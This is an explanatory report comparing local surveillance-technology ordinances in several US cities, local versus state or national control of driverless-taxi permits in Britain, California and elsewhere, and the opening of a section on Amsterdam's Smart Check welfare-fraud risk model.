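In San Francisco, a device that anonymously counts people entering a park goes through the same procedure as a drone capable of facial recognition. The auditors considered this a waste of limited staff time, since San Francisco had one full-time employee administering its ordinance, compared with four full-time employees and one part-timer on San José's privacy and AI team. The supervisors rejected the auditors' recommendation to amend the ordinance, saying that the city already took a risk-based approach in practice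 and that treating every surveillance tool as risky promoted consistency between departments.

San José's approach can limit residents' say because city staff decide which tools are high-risk, and therefore which proposals reach the elected council. A mistaken "medium" rating would let a trial go ahead without any elected official considering it.

San José asks for better evidence once a tool is in use. Each use plan specifies how the department will measure the tool's performance, and the department publishes the results every year. Its 2023 report on gunshot detection classified 64% of the alerts as correct and 19% as false. It had no figure for shots that the system missed. San Francisco's most recent equivalent report gave only the number of alerts.

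### What the ordinances leave out

**Emergencies.** San Francisco lets a department use an unapproved tool when there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The department must stop within seven days, or sooner if the emergency ends, and report to the supervisors within 60 days of the emergency's start. Nobody independently decides whether the situation qualified. The auditors found that the police had submitted two of six such reports late, one by 45 days. The stricter model bill lets departments deviate from approved policies only in response to a formally declared state of emergency.

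City police officers often join task forces led by federal agencies such as the FBI, where they may use federal equipment under federal supervision. The model bill binds city departments but has no specific rule for these officers. San Diego exempted them from its ordinance. Cities also differ on when police can use information that another agency collected. San Francisco requires approval for an agreement to receive such data regularly, but generally not for a single exchange.

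California law prevents local governments from obstructing the investigations of sheriffs and of district attorneys, the elected county prosecutors. In San Francisco, either can exempt a tool by certifying in writing that it is necessary for an investigation or prosecution and that following the ordinance would obstruct that work. If explaining why would itself obstruct the work, they need only declare that it would. The supervisors can ask questions at a hearing, but they cannot refuse the exemption. The auditors counted 26 exempt tools at the district attorney's office and 22 at the sheriff's. As a result, the probation department needs an approved policy to use GPS tracking, but the sheriff does not.

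**Secrecy agreements.** Vendors sometimes require police to keep a product's details confidential. For years, the FBI made local forces sign non-disclosure agreements before they could buy cell-site simulators, devices that imitate a phone mast to locate nearby phones. Such an agreement could stop a department from publishing a tool's error rate after a trial. The model bill voids any contract term that conflicts with the ordinance, including a non-disclosure agreement. San Francisco's ordinance has no such clause.

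The ordinances regulate tools that gather or process information about identifiable people, not AI in general. San Francisco's ordinance lists 17 exclusions, including medical equipment, traffic-light control systems, and ordinary business records. It applies to city departments, so it does not cover an essay-marking pilot in the separately governed school district or a company testing driverless taxis.

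Welfare software is harder to classify. A benefit-fraud score like Amsterdam's Smart Check processes personal information, so it might fit San Francisco's broad definition of surveillance technology. But since the 2024 amendments, the ordinance has excluded information that people provide voluntarily, with a chance to decline, if a department needs it to provide a benefit and uses it only for that purpose. A department could argue that claimants had that choice, although declining would mean going without the benefit. Claimants could reply that scoring them for fraud is a different purpose. Reviewers could identify the risk more directly with San José's questions about punishment, sensitive data and consent.

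## Do surveillance-technology ordinances change what police adopt?

City councils with a surveillance-technology ordinance approve almost everything their police ask for. They often change the rules for using a tool before approving it, and sometimes a mayor or department drops a proposal before the vote. It is much harder to tell whether police end up with fewer tools than they would have had without the ordinance, because the main studies look only at whether officials follow the procedure.

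### How many places use their laws

An ordinance can change what police adopt only if officials apply it. In *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing*, Fidler (2020) reviewed public documents from the 14 places that then had such ordinances to see what officials had done since introducing them.

| What officials had done by September 2020 | Places |
|---|---|
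| Approved purchases or use policies, demanded changes to policies and published annual reports | Santa Clara County, Oakland, Davis |
| Approved purchases or uses and published annual reports | Seattle |
| Published reports only | Cambridge, Berkeley, San Francisco |
| Nothing (inactive) | Somerville, Lawrence, Yellow Springs, Palo Alto |
| Too new to judge | Madison, New York City |
| Fidler could not tell | Nashville |

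Fidler classed the seven places in the first three rows as active, but the standard was low. San Francisco qualified by publishing reports, although its supervisors had not yet approved any use policies. Officials did not always use strictly worded laws, either. Of the three places that banned secrecy agreements with vendors, Oakland applied its law fully, but Lawrence and Yellow Springs were inactive.

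The inactive places tended to be smaller, and Fidler suggested that their police might not have needed anything that required a vote. Somerville, Massachusetts, where the rules came from a mayoral order, is an example. When a police department makes no requests, the public documents would look much the same whether the rules deterred it, it had no interest in new tools, or it acquired them without asking. Neighbouring Cambridge had published reports but was still conducting its first review of purchases and use policies, so its council had not yet had much chance to refuse requests.

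### Why refusals are rare

In *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* (2022), a briefing urging Portland, Oregon, to pass a surveillance ordinance, supporters of these laws compiled figures for the seven Californian jurisdictions that had one in January 2022. They knew of one proposal that a governing body had permanently rejected, and of no governing body that had ordered a department to stop using a tool it already had. Governing bodies had sent several other proposals back to staff for more analysis or changes to the draft policy.

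The briefing does not give the total number of proposals, but Santa Clara County had introduced policies covering more than 130 types of technology, and the other six jurisdictions averaged about ten policies each. One rejection among roughly 190 would be about 0.5%. The briefing was meant to reassure Portland that the laws were workable, which was a reason to stress how rarely councils refused. But police experience supports its account. It quotes Darren Pytel, the police chief of Davis, as saying that the council had so far "approved most of what we've asked for".

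According to the briefing, the ordinances usually affect the use policy. Residents and outside experts comment on the draft, staff amend it several times, and the governing body then adopts it. The briefing does not describe the amendments, so it is unclear whether police gave up anything they wanted.

Seattle's council has a similar record. The city's *Adopted Surveillance Impact Report Register* lists about 30 tools, from police licence-plate readers to a spotting scope for reading electricity meters from a distance. The council approved them all, but a register of adopted reports would leave out proposals that failed. In early 2024 the city proposed a pilot of three tools against gun violence in areas that might include downtown and the Chinatown-International District. The tools were street cameras, a crime centre where staff could see several video streams on a map, and a system that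 locates gunshots by sound.

Public comment ran from 5 February to 12 April. On 31 May the mayor announced that the gunshot system would not go ahead, and in October the council approved the other two. The register contains no explanation of the mayor's decision, and the city removed the gunshot system's files from the page. A count of the votes alone would show two proposals, both approved, and omit the third that was dropped.

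In a comparable case in Oakland in March 2020, the city's Privacy Advisory Commission objected to a $75,000 grant that the Chamber of Commerce had proposed for cameras on private property in Chinatown. The cameras would have shared their footage with the police. Southerland counts this among the cases in which the law held back surveillance.

The approval rate can be very misleading because it omits tools that police drop before submitting them. A department might want ten tools, drop three because it expects a refusal, and submit seven. If the council approves six, the approval rate is 86%, but the law has stopped four tools. The rate would be the same if the department had wanted only seven tools and the law had stopped one.

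### San Francisco's compliance audit

San Francisco had 53 approved use policies in August 2024, according to the San Francisco Controller's Office. The supervisors adopted the first in July 2021, two years after passing the ordinance. Departments should have proposed policies for all their older tools by December 2019. Of the 31 older tools that still had no approved policy in October 2025, 22 belonged to the police, including GPS trackers and reconnaissance robots. The police had approved policies for some of their best-known tools, such as licence-plate readers, gunshot detection and surveillance cameras.

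The committee that administers the ordinance blamed a staff shortage and the pandemic. The law added to the workload by requiring the same review for low-risk tools as for high-risk ones. Departments also had little reason to hurry, since they could keep using the older tools in the meantime. Secure Justice, a non-profit that campaigns against state abuse of power, wrote to the police in June 2023 alleging that the missing documents broke the law, and took legal action against the city in July 2024.

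The auditors also checked whether departments had followed the steps for approval and annual reporting. They tested one tool from each of 11 departments for approval and one from each of 12 departments for reporting. They chose the departments for convenience, so the results may not be typical of the whole city. Most departments had skipped approval steps, which the auditors considered harmless because the city's ordinary lawmaking procedure already covers those steps.

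All 12 annual reports arrived on time, but some were nearly empty. In its report on its drones, the fire department wrote only that "The technology has been used according to policy." The homelessness department called its security camera effective but gave no supporting data. The supervisors could not have weighed benefits against risks from such reports, and no office was responsible for checking what departments submitted.

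The 53 policies show that departments had to describe and justify those uses in public, which they did not have to do before 2019. The auditors measured compliance but did not examine whether the law had led any department to give up a tool or decide against buying one.

### What the laws bring to light

Southerland studied Seattle, Oakland, Berkeley and San Francisco because each had created a separate body to advise the council on surveillance. He looked for benefits and failures in public records, news reports and interviews with people who apply the laws, and did not try to measure an average effect. He found that the laws made police surveillance more visible when police complied, and sometimes led to bans.

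In Seattle, a member of the advisory group learned through the process that the transport department was measuring traffic by detecting Wi-Fi signals from phones and other devices. The public had not known how much the city could track. The city now lists the system, Acyclica, in its register, which describes the data as anonymised and deleted within 24 hours. The council approved the system, so in this case the law made its use public but did not end it.

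The Seattle police also broke the rules. A resident's 2020 records request revealed that a detective had acquired and used Clearview AI's face-matching software without approval. This did not come to light through the ordinance, but the ordinance made the detective's conduct a clear violation. The department reprimanded the detective, and the council put facial recognition under the ordinance. A campaign over the following months led King County, which includes Seattle, to ban government use of the technology in 2021.

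While reviewing software for analysing crime reports in 2020, Oakland's commission found a predictive policing function that the police had not proposed as a separate tool. The commission proposed a ban on predictive policing and biometric surveillance, which the city adopted in January 2021. A count of rejected proposals would not include this ban, even though it removed two kinds of tool from the police's options.

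The commission had much less success with licence-plate readers. It began reviewing them in March 2019 and recommended in February 2021 that the council bar the police from using them for two years. The police had not carried out regular audits, documented requests to share data or given the council annual reports. They also wanted to keep the data for two years, although the commission found that most searches took place within 48 hours of collection. It could identify only one crime that the readers had been instrumental in solving.

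Brian Hofer, the commission's chair, sued the city in 2021 for failing to comply with the ordinance. The police kept using the readers during the lawsuit. In their January 2022 briefing, supporters cited the lack of disciplinary action under the Californian laws as a sign that staff could comply. Oakland's experience suggests another explanation, that nobody with the power to punish violations was using it.

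### San Diego's two camera systems

In 2016 San Diego's council decided to spend $30.3 million upgrading the city's streetlights, according to the Times of San Diego. The Sustainability Department had proposed sensors that would give residents information on traffic and parking. The police took more than a year to realise that some 3,000 of the lights contained cameras, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article on the website of the campaign group PANA. They began using the footage in 2018. It helped them investigate a fatal shooting at a restaurant and later helped convict a sheriff's deputy who had shot a fleeing man.

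San Diego had no surveillance-technology ordinance when its police began using traffic cameras to investigate crimes, so privacy and civil rights groups had to organise against a system that was already running. An ordinance like the ACLU's model bill would have required the council's approval first. In September 2020 the mayor ordered the sensors and cameras off until the city had an ordinance (Wray, 2023, *San Diego extends deadline for surveillance technology review by three years*).

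The ordinance became final in August 2022, with a one-year grace period to review existing tools, according to the public broadcaster KPBS (2022). But the new Privacy Advisory Board did not meet until March 2023, when the grace period was half over. Departments eventually identified more than 300 tools that met the definition, including email newsletter software and programs for tracking residents' complaints, according to KPBS (2023).

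San Diego's ordinance required an impact report, a use policy and a meeting in each of the nine council districts for every tool. A mayoral adviser calculated that this meant about 2,700 meetings for the existing tools alone. Attendance at some meetings was reportedly low. The city had forecast that the ordinance would take more staff time, mostly for writing reports and attending community meetings. The advisory board wanted to know more about vendors before giving its advice, but staff could not engage a vendor until the council had approved the tool.

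No tool had completed the process by July 2023, when the council voted unanimously to extend the deadline to 2026. Without the extension, San Diego would probably have had to stop using some tools it needed every day. The supporters' briefing had found no undue administrative burden in seven other Californian jurisdictions. But most of them had introduced only about ten policies each, while San Diego was trying to review 300 tools at once.

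In March 2023, the police asked for a new system that would put cameras back on some streetlights and add licence-plate readers, at a cost of about $4 million. The privacy board recommended that the council reject it because the police had not provided enough meaningful information. The council approved it anyway, and the contract with Flock Safety, a maker of licence-plate readers, took effect that year. The review had lasted eight months. According to the San Diego Union-Tribune (2024), it was the only one the city had completed when the council next amended the law. At that speed, reviewing 300 tools one after another would take 200 years, though the city could review several together.

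The city responded to the backlog partly by narrowing the law. In 2023 the council excluded databases for internal administration. The following year it exempted security cameras at public facilities and a police database that US Customs and Border Protection can also access, according to Courthouse News. The mayor's office also wanted to cut the board's review period from 90 days to 60, but the council kept it at 90, KPBS (2024) reported. Some privacy advocates blamed the law's wording less than the city, which had not produced a definitive list of its tools and had long left a board seat vacant.

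In April 2025 the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board reviewed the police's annual surveillance report. Its review, *San Diego Police Department’s 2025 Annual Surveillance Report* (2025), criticised the police for using few and inconsistent measures of performance, but recommended that the council approve the report with changes. The council let the police continue using licence-plate readers that year.

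Opposition grew in 2026 as residents worried about the Trump administration's immigration crackdown and who could search the data. In October one council member withdrew his support and a committee voted to end the contract. Then news broke that the police had used the readers to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim with whom he was allegedly having an inappropriate relationship. Two more members who had voted for the readers in 2025 changed their position, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026).

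On 16 November the council voted 7 to 0, with two members absent, to stop the police from using the readers. It also voted 5 to 2 to withdraw approval for the streetlight cameras, because the city could not separate the two systems in its nearly $12 million contract (Balc, 2026, *San Diego shuts off all ALPR, Smart Streetlight cameras*). By noon the next day, all but two police administrators had lost access. San Diego appears to be the largest US city to have shut off its fixed licence-plate readers.

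The ordinance's annual review gave the council a regular occasion to withdraw approval, and the council president brought the vote forward from December when the tracking became known. But under the same law, the council had approved the system in 2023, against its own board's advice, and again in 2025. Complaints about missing performance data do not seem to have changed many votes, whereas a single controversial use changed two within weeks.

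The police said their rules allowed them to use the readers to investigate specific allegations of officer misconduct, and that they had done so in six cases. If that is correct, the council was objecting to a use permitted by the policy it had approved. The change was also selective, since at the same meeting the council let the police keep dozens of other surveillance tools.

### The charge that review legitimises surveillance

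Some opponents of police surveillance think these laws do more harm than good. Southerland, who favours abolishing police surveillance tools altogether, sets out their argument. Once the police have completed the steps an ordinance requires before they use a tool, officials can answer any later complaint by pointing out that the community had its say and the council approved. The law may therefore make a tool harder to remove than if the police had bought it quietly.

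According to Southerland, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a Los Angeles campaign group, and its partner Free Radicals argue that transparency, training and oversight leave police algorithms essentially unchanged, and that campaigners should focus on abolishing these systems.

Some of the best evidence for critics of these laws comes from people who support them. Michael Ford, who manages parking programmes in Oakland's transport department, is quoted in the Californian briefing as saying that the process helped his proposals "sail through the City Council with unanimous votes" after the privacy commission endorsed them. The briefing lists this kind of confidence among the benefits, but a critic could take it as proof that an advisory body makes approval easier. Ford also said the questions had made his staff deal with issues they might have overlooked, so his programmes may have deserved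 some of that confidence.

Southerland accepts much of the criticism but concludes that campaigners should use the laws anyway. His main reason is that the laws reveal tools and violations that opponents can campaign against, as happened with predictive policing in Oakland. He also wants to amend the laws and shift power towards the people whom the police watch most. The advisory groups in all four cities could only make recommendations, and four of the seven unpaid positions on Seattle's were filled when he studied it.

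Abolitionists also have to consider what police do without effective review. Seattle's earlier ordinance, passed in 2013, required council approval for surveillance purchases. The police secretly acquired Geofeedia, software that tracks social media users by location, and the city's chief technology officer later agreed that this might have violated the ordinance. A tool that avoids review lacks the legitimacy of a public vote, but opponents cannot challenge it until a journalist or resident discovers it.

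San Diego's experience partly supports both sides. Approval protected the licence-plate readers for three years, and the annual review then gave opponents a way to remove them. The argument therefore depends heavily on how often councils withdraw approval. The Californian briefing recorded no such case by January 2022, when the oldest of the seven laws was less than six years old.

### Why none of this proves cause

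In three of these cities, political pressure stopped or cut back a major surveillance project before it produced a working ordinance. Seattle's police dropped two drones and deactivated a wireless network that could track phones after a public outcry that led to the 2013 law. In 2014 Oakland's council cut back a $10.9 million plan to link more than 700 cameras and other sensors across the city, limiting it to the port and the airport. Its ordinance followed in 2018. San Diego turned off 3,000 streetlight cameras two years before its law took effect.

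A simple comparison between cities is unreliable because cities that pass ordinances tend to have organised privacy groups and recent scandals, so their police might have become more cautious anyway. If these cities had fewer surveillance tools than others, the law might not be the reason. A comparison over time has a similar problem, because police may avoid controversial purchases for a year or two after a scandal, whether or not the council passes a law.

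An ordinance might also increase the number of tools the police keep, if the critics are right that approval makes tools more acceptable. Approval rates cannot settle this, because a high rate could mean that the law deters bad proposals, improves them or merely gives them official approval.

A better study would match cities that passed an ordinance with similar cities that nearly did, and follow both groups for several years before and after. Researchers would need to count the tools police requested, withdrew, changed and stopped using, not just those councils approved. They would also have to allow for differences between the laws, with only a few dozen places to study. Even then, as Southerland points out, it may be impossible to know whether police decided against a tool because of the law or for another reason.

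The biggest practical problem for a study would be getting data on the comparison cities. An ordinance requires departments to list their surveillance tools and report on them, so cities with these laws have relatively good records. Police elsewhere often have no duty to publish a list. A researcher relying on public documents could easily conclude that cities with ordinances use more surveillance, because they disclose more of it.

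## What difference does a local veto make to driverless taxi trials?

In Britain, the national regulator cannot permit a driverless taxi service without the consent of the authority that licenses ordinary taxis in the area. In California, two state agencies decide, and cities can only comment. San Francisco therefore provides evidence of what happens without a veto. There is much less evidence from Britain, because no company had applied for a permit by mid-October 2026.

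### How Britain grants a permit

Since 15 May 2026, companies have been able to apply for an automated passenger services permit. It covers services with nobody in the driving seat, and also trials in which a safety driver supervises a car that its makers hope will later drive itself. The government's guidance for councils, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), describes the steps:

1. The company discusses its plan with the local licensing authority. These talks are voluntary and have no time limit.
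2. The company applies to the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which already enforces the rules for lorries and coaches.
3. The DVSA consults emergency services and traffic authorities, the bodies that manage the roads, if it expects the service to affect them substantially.
4. The DVSA asks the licensing authority for consent in writing. The authority has six weeks to answer yes or no.
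5. If the answer is yes, the DVSA decides whether to grant the permit and on what conditions. If the answer is no, the application ends.

A different national body, the Vehicle Certification Agency, judges whether the car can drive itself safely and legally. It may limit its approval to certain streets or weather. The local authority does not have to assess the car's driving, and the guidance suggests it consider other questions, such as how many cars the company would run, where they would wait between journeys and whether the service fits local transport policy. The law does not list permitted grounds for refusal, so an authority could refuse because it expects more traffic. The company has no specific right of appeal, though it could use the authority's complaints procedure.

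Section 85 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires consent from every taxi licensing authority in whose area the service may run. Section 86 applies the same rule to bus-like services in places where a public body controls the bus network, such as Transport for London (TfL) in London. Elsewhere, a driverless bus needs no local consent.

The law treats the authority as having consented if it refuses without giving written reasons or does not answer within six weeks. A council whose licensing committee meets every two months would have to call a special meeting or leave the decision to an official.

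The authority that licenses taxis holds the veto, not the one that manages the roads. London's boroughs manage most of the city's streets, but only Transport for London can refuse a service, because it licenses the city's taxis. In parts of England with two levels of council, the district licenses taxis and could block a service, while the county manages the roads and could only give its views.

### One chance to refuse

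A licensing authority has little power once it has consented, and it cannot withdraw its consent. If a car crashes, the DVSA can restrict, suspend or withdraw the permit. It must consider the authority's comments first, but the authority cannot make the DVSA act. TfL's director of strategy, Christina Calderato, told the London Assembly that TfL has "no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street" (Wright, 2026, *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout*).

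Section 85 lets the authority refuse consent but not attach conditions to it, which is normally a weaker power than being able to do both. The authority can partly make up for this by bargaining before the company applies. Suppose TfL warns a company that it will refuse any application for more than 50 cars. The company applies for 50, TfL consents, and the DVSA must decide on the service as TfL approved it. If the company later wants 80 cars, it needs consent again. TfL could therefore enforce a limit on fleet size, but it would find it much harder to enforce a promise to share data or to answer calls from the fire service quickly, unless the DVSA made that promise a condition of the permit.

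Companies can also do a lot without local approval. Under the government's code of practice, they can test on any public road without passengers if a licensed driver, in or out of the car, is ready to take control. The code encourages them to work with local authorities, according to *Automated passenger services permitting in London* (Connick, 2026), a letter from a Department for Transport official, but the code is not legally binding. Driverless deliveries of food or shopping would not need TfL's approval either, according to *Ministers urged to give TfL final say on driverless taxis*.

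### The dispute over London

The government announced in June 2025 that it would open the permit scheme in spring 2026, more than a year before the rest of the Act takes effect, so that it could learn from small deployments first. TfL was less keen, and warned in April 2026 that no existing automated vehicle met its licensing standards for carrying paying passengers (Stonham, 2026, *Khan and Alexander face standoff over Robotaxi approval in London*).

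Connick defended the division of powers for its consistency and expertise. One national body applies the same safety standards everywhere, and local authorities consider local effects. The division follows a recommendation by the Law Commissions, the official bodies that advise on law reform, which had found that existing taxi licensing was poorly suited to driverless cars. The trade association techUK also wants local decisions to be consistent with national guidelines, to avoid "fragmented local variation".

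The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) calls for the government to let Transport for London (TfL) issue permits for driverless taxis itself, as it already does for ordinary taxis. The committee was not convinced that safety results from US cities would carry over to London's more complex roads. It also noted that the cars on trial were not wheelchair accessible and that nobody would be on board to help a passenger having a medical emergency. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, was lobbying for more powers by November and had raised the possibility of limiting the number of cars, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026).

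In a YouGov survey of 1,053 Londoners for the Assembly in June 2026, 42% opposed driverless taxis and 29% supported them. A veto gives opponents some influence, but only through TfL, whose board the mayor chairs.

According to Wright, none of the three groups planning driverless taxi services in London had applied to the DVSA by 15 October 2026. The groups were Waymo, Uber with the British company Wayve, and the Lyft-owned app Freenow with China's Baidu. TfL therefore had no formal request to consent to or refuse, and no decision had become public by early December.

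The veto may still have slowed the companies down. TfL had not published its guidance on how it would judge applications, and anonymous sources told the *Financial Times* that this was why the government had missed its target. Kersley (2026) interviewed people at TfL and the companies for *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year* and found a more complicated set of causes, including infighting at TfL, a political struggle at City Hall and the limits of the technology. Wright adds that the new government under Andy Burnham seemed uneasy about the pace. Because the delay had several causes, it is weak evidence of the veto's own effect.

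The companies' public behaviour is better evidence that the veto matters. In September 2026 Waymo published a "Vision for London", saying it was "ready to work with London to earn its consent". A company that needed only the DVSA's approval would have had less reason to make that offer.

### Wayve's supervised cars

Uber and Wayve started carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026 without using the driverless permit. TfL licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, the category for ordinary pre-booked minicabs. A licensed driver must sit at the wheel, ready to take over, and remains legally responsible for the journey. Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that nobody in London had completed even the first stage of the driverless permit.

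TfL approved up to 15 vehicles for a year, according to the London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026). The service launched with 12, on an app with about 45,000 other licensed drivers in the city. TfL had to license the operator, driver and vehicle, and its experts checked that Wayve's added cameras did not compromise passenger safety. Radio X's *Uber robotaxis set for London debut after getting minicab licences* reports that the GMB union, which represents private hire drivers, called the decision "a worrying development". The union's regional organiser said new technology should not go ahead until people had considered the effects on everyone involved, including how drivers who lose their jobs would get help to retrain and find other work.

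TfL has more control over these supervised cars than it would have over driverless ones. It can set the size of the trial and the standards for each vehicle, and as the licensing authority it still oversees the drivers and the operator. The committee's chair, Caroline Russell, was not surprised by the approval but did not expect TfL to consent to driverless operation yet. A year of supervised rides might help TfL decide whether to consent, though they cannot show how the cars perform when nobody on board can take over.

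The committee also heard from Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when driverless taxis arrived there. He questioned the operators' safety claims. His agency had raised similar doubts in 2023 but had no power to act on them.

### San Francisco's objections in 2023

California's Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a car may drive on public roads without a human. The California Public Utilities Commission, another state agency, decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. Companies must notify the local authorities before they test driverless cars, and cities can submit comments to the commission, but neither agency needs a city's consent.

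By summer 2023 two companies were running driverless cars in San Francisco. Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Cruise was majority-owned by General Motors. Both asked the commission for permission to charge for driverless rides anywhere in the city at any hour. Cruise could already charge for them at night in some districts and give free rides across the city all day.

The city's transport agencies and fire department objected. The fire department had recorded 55 cases that year in which driverless cars got in the way of its crews. Cars had driven through emergency tape, approached hoses in use and stopped in front of fire engines. Firefighters might lose several minutes waiting for the company's staff to move a car. Transport officials had also collected almost 600 reports of incidents since spring 2022, many involving cars that stopped unexpectedly in traffic.

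The city wanted the commission to allow more cars in stages, not ban them, and to collect better data at each stage, including on cars that blocked traffic without hitting anything. Cruise replied that, by its own calculation, its cars had 54% fewer collisions in their first million driverless miles than human drivers in a comparable setting.

On 10 August 2023 the commission approved both requests by 3 votes to 1, after hours of public comment. Commissioner John Reynolds, a former Cruise lawyer, acknowledged that the commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers, but believed the cars could make roads safer. Genevieve Shiroma, who voted against, wanted more information first about how the cars interfered with emergency crews.

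The next evening, about ten Cruise cars stopped in the North Beach district and blocked traffic. Cruise blamed an overloaded mobile phone network near a music festival. On 17 August a Cruise car collided with a fire engine on its way to an emergency, and the car's passenger suffered minor injuries. The DMV then asked Cruise to halve its fleet while it investigated. Eight days after the commission's vote, Cruise agreed to run at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

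### The October collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The driverless car braked hard but still hit her, and she ended up underneath it. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car began pulling over to the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet at up to seven miles an hour before it stopped. She survived with serious injuries.

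The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It concluded that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. DMV officials said the video Cruise showed them ended before the car dragged the woman, but Cruise disputed their account. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, later reported that staff had tried to play the whole video at meetings with regulators. A poor internet connection may have prevented officials from seeing all of it, and the staff did not tell them about the dragging.

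Cruise stopped its driverless service in every city two days after the suspension. In November 2024 the company admitted submitting a false report to federal safety investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's driverless taxis the following month.

### Which predictions came true

The city was right that driverless taxis were a problem for emergency crews. The problem already existed when the commission voted, and the collision with the fire engine came a week later. The city had also argued that the regulators lacked the information they needed. The DMV's dispute with Cruise over the video supports that, although the city was complaining about routine reporting, not about what a company might leave out after a crash.

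The city mostly warned about cars stopping at the wrong time. It did not predict the kind of failure that ended Cruise's service, which happened in October when a car moved instead of staying where it was.

Waymo, which the city had also opposed, has a better record. In a 2025 paper, Waymo researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles in four cities with estimates for human drivers and found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The analysis was done in-house, but it covers far more miles than anyone had data on in 2023. On injuries, the state's decision to let Waymo expand looks sound.

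Driverless taxis have continued to block traffic. In December 2025 a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stalled at junctions and held up traffic until the company paused its service. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go, and that staff fell behind because so many requests arrived at once. A city official worried about cars blocking fire engines would have good reason to ask what would happen to a whole fleet in an earthquake.

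Vetoing the August expansion would not necessarily have prevented the October collision. The car had no passengers, and Cruise already had permission to run driverless cars across the city at that hour. The expansion may have put more cars on the road, but the DMV had halved the fleet before the collision. Under Britain's rules, an empty test car would not need local consent, but someone would have to be ready to take control, and they might have stopped the car from pulling over.

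San Francisco also asked for expansion in stages, with data at each stage, which a British-style veto does not provide. Section 85 would have let the city only approve or block the service, so if it supported the service but not the pace, it would have had to negotiate the stages before giving consent. After the collision, it would have had no more power to stop the cars than it had in California. The DMV took 22 days to suspend Cruise, and in Britain that decision would belong to the DVSA.

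### What US cities can still do

In 2024, California's legislature considered a bill that would have given cities some power over driverless taxis, but it did not pass. A different law passed that year addressed the fire department's concern. Since July 2026, emergency officials have been able to send companies an electronic message marking an area, and the companies must direct their cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes. The law also lets police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. These rules gave San Francisco some of what it wanted, three years after it objected.

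Cities have more control over property they own. San Francisco owns its airport, and Waymo needed a permit to pick up passengers there. The permit, granted in September 2025, required Waymo to test first with a specialist at the wheel, then carry employees, and only then serve the public. This is close to the staged approach that the state commission had rejected for the city's streets in 2023.

Cities can also use planning and noise rules. In late 2025 Santa Monica, near Los Angeles, told Waymo to stop charging cars overnight at two sites after neighbours complained about lights and beeping, and the dispute went to court. Such rules do not regulate the driving, but they can restrict where a taxi fleet charges.

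A resolution is much weaker than a veto because it normally states a position but binds no one. San Diego's September 2026 resolution on driverless taxis could not override state permits. Minneapolis council members have instead pursued an ordinance that would require a human monitor. An ordinance is binding, but a state legislature can usually preempt it. New York City had more power in 2025 because state law still required a driver and the city ran its own permit system for tests. The city let Waymo test up to eight cars, with a specialist at the wheel.

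Texas shows how little a community can do when only the state may regulate driverless cars. In autumn 2025 the school district in Austin recorded at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses that had stopped for children. It asked the company to keep its cars off the road while pupils were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused, and the violations continued after a software update that it had expected to fix them. In December the company issued a recall to update the software again, while the federal road safety regulator investigated. The district's records helped expose the fault, but the district could not pause the service while Waymo worked on a repair.

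### Hearings and route approval elsewhere

Japan, Germany and Switzerland involve local government in ways that fall between the British and Californian models. Japan's Road Traffic Act, as amended from April 2023, requires a permit from the public safety commission of the prefecture, or region. Before granting one, the commission must hear the opinion of the mayor of each municipality on the route, which is not binding, and must find that a passenger service would benefit local residents. Under Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving, a federal agency approves the vehicle, and an authority chosen by each federal state approves the operating area after hearing the municipalities affected. Switzerland gives its regions, called cantons, the strongest power of the three. Under its ordinance on automated driving, in force since March 2025, a federal office approves the vehicle type and the canton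 decides which routes driverless vehicles may use. A canton could therefore exclude a junction it considers unsuitable and still allow the trial.

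## What happened when benefit claimants objected to a fraud-detection trial?

Amsterdam's Participation Council, a panel of claimants and their advocates, advised the city against Smart Check, a risk score for benefit fraud. The city still tried it on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023, then dropped it because officials could not be sure that it treated people equally.

The public record of the trial is unusually full. In 2023, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked the city for the model's code and documents and got them at once. It then examined the model with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Data protection law barred the city from sharing applicants' files, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and sent back totals. The journalists had to trust these figures, but they largely matched the city's unpublished internal reports.

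### How Smart Check scored an application

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reviews the application and can pass it to the city's investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. Payments can be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which the Pulitzer Center republished from MIT Technology Review.

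The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to replace the caseworker's first selection of cases to investigate. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. The city mainly wanted to keep applicants out of debt, because they have to repay any excess benefits, according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025). Officials forecast that the model would spare up to 125 residents from debt collection and save €2.4 million each year.

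Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff could see how much an applicant's assets, for example, had raised the score. The 15 inputs did not include gender, nationality or age, or postcodes, which can indirectly reveal ethnicity. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

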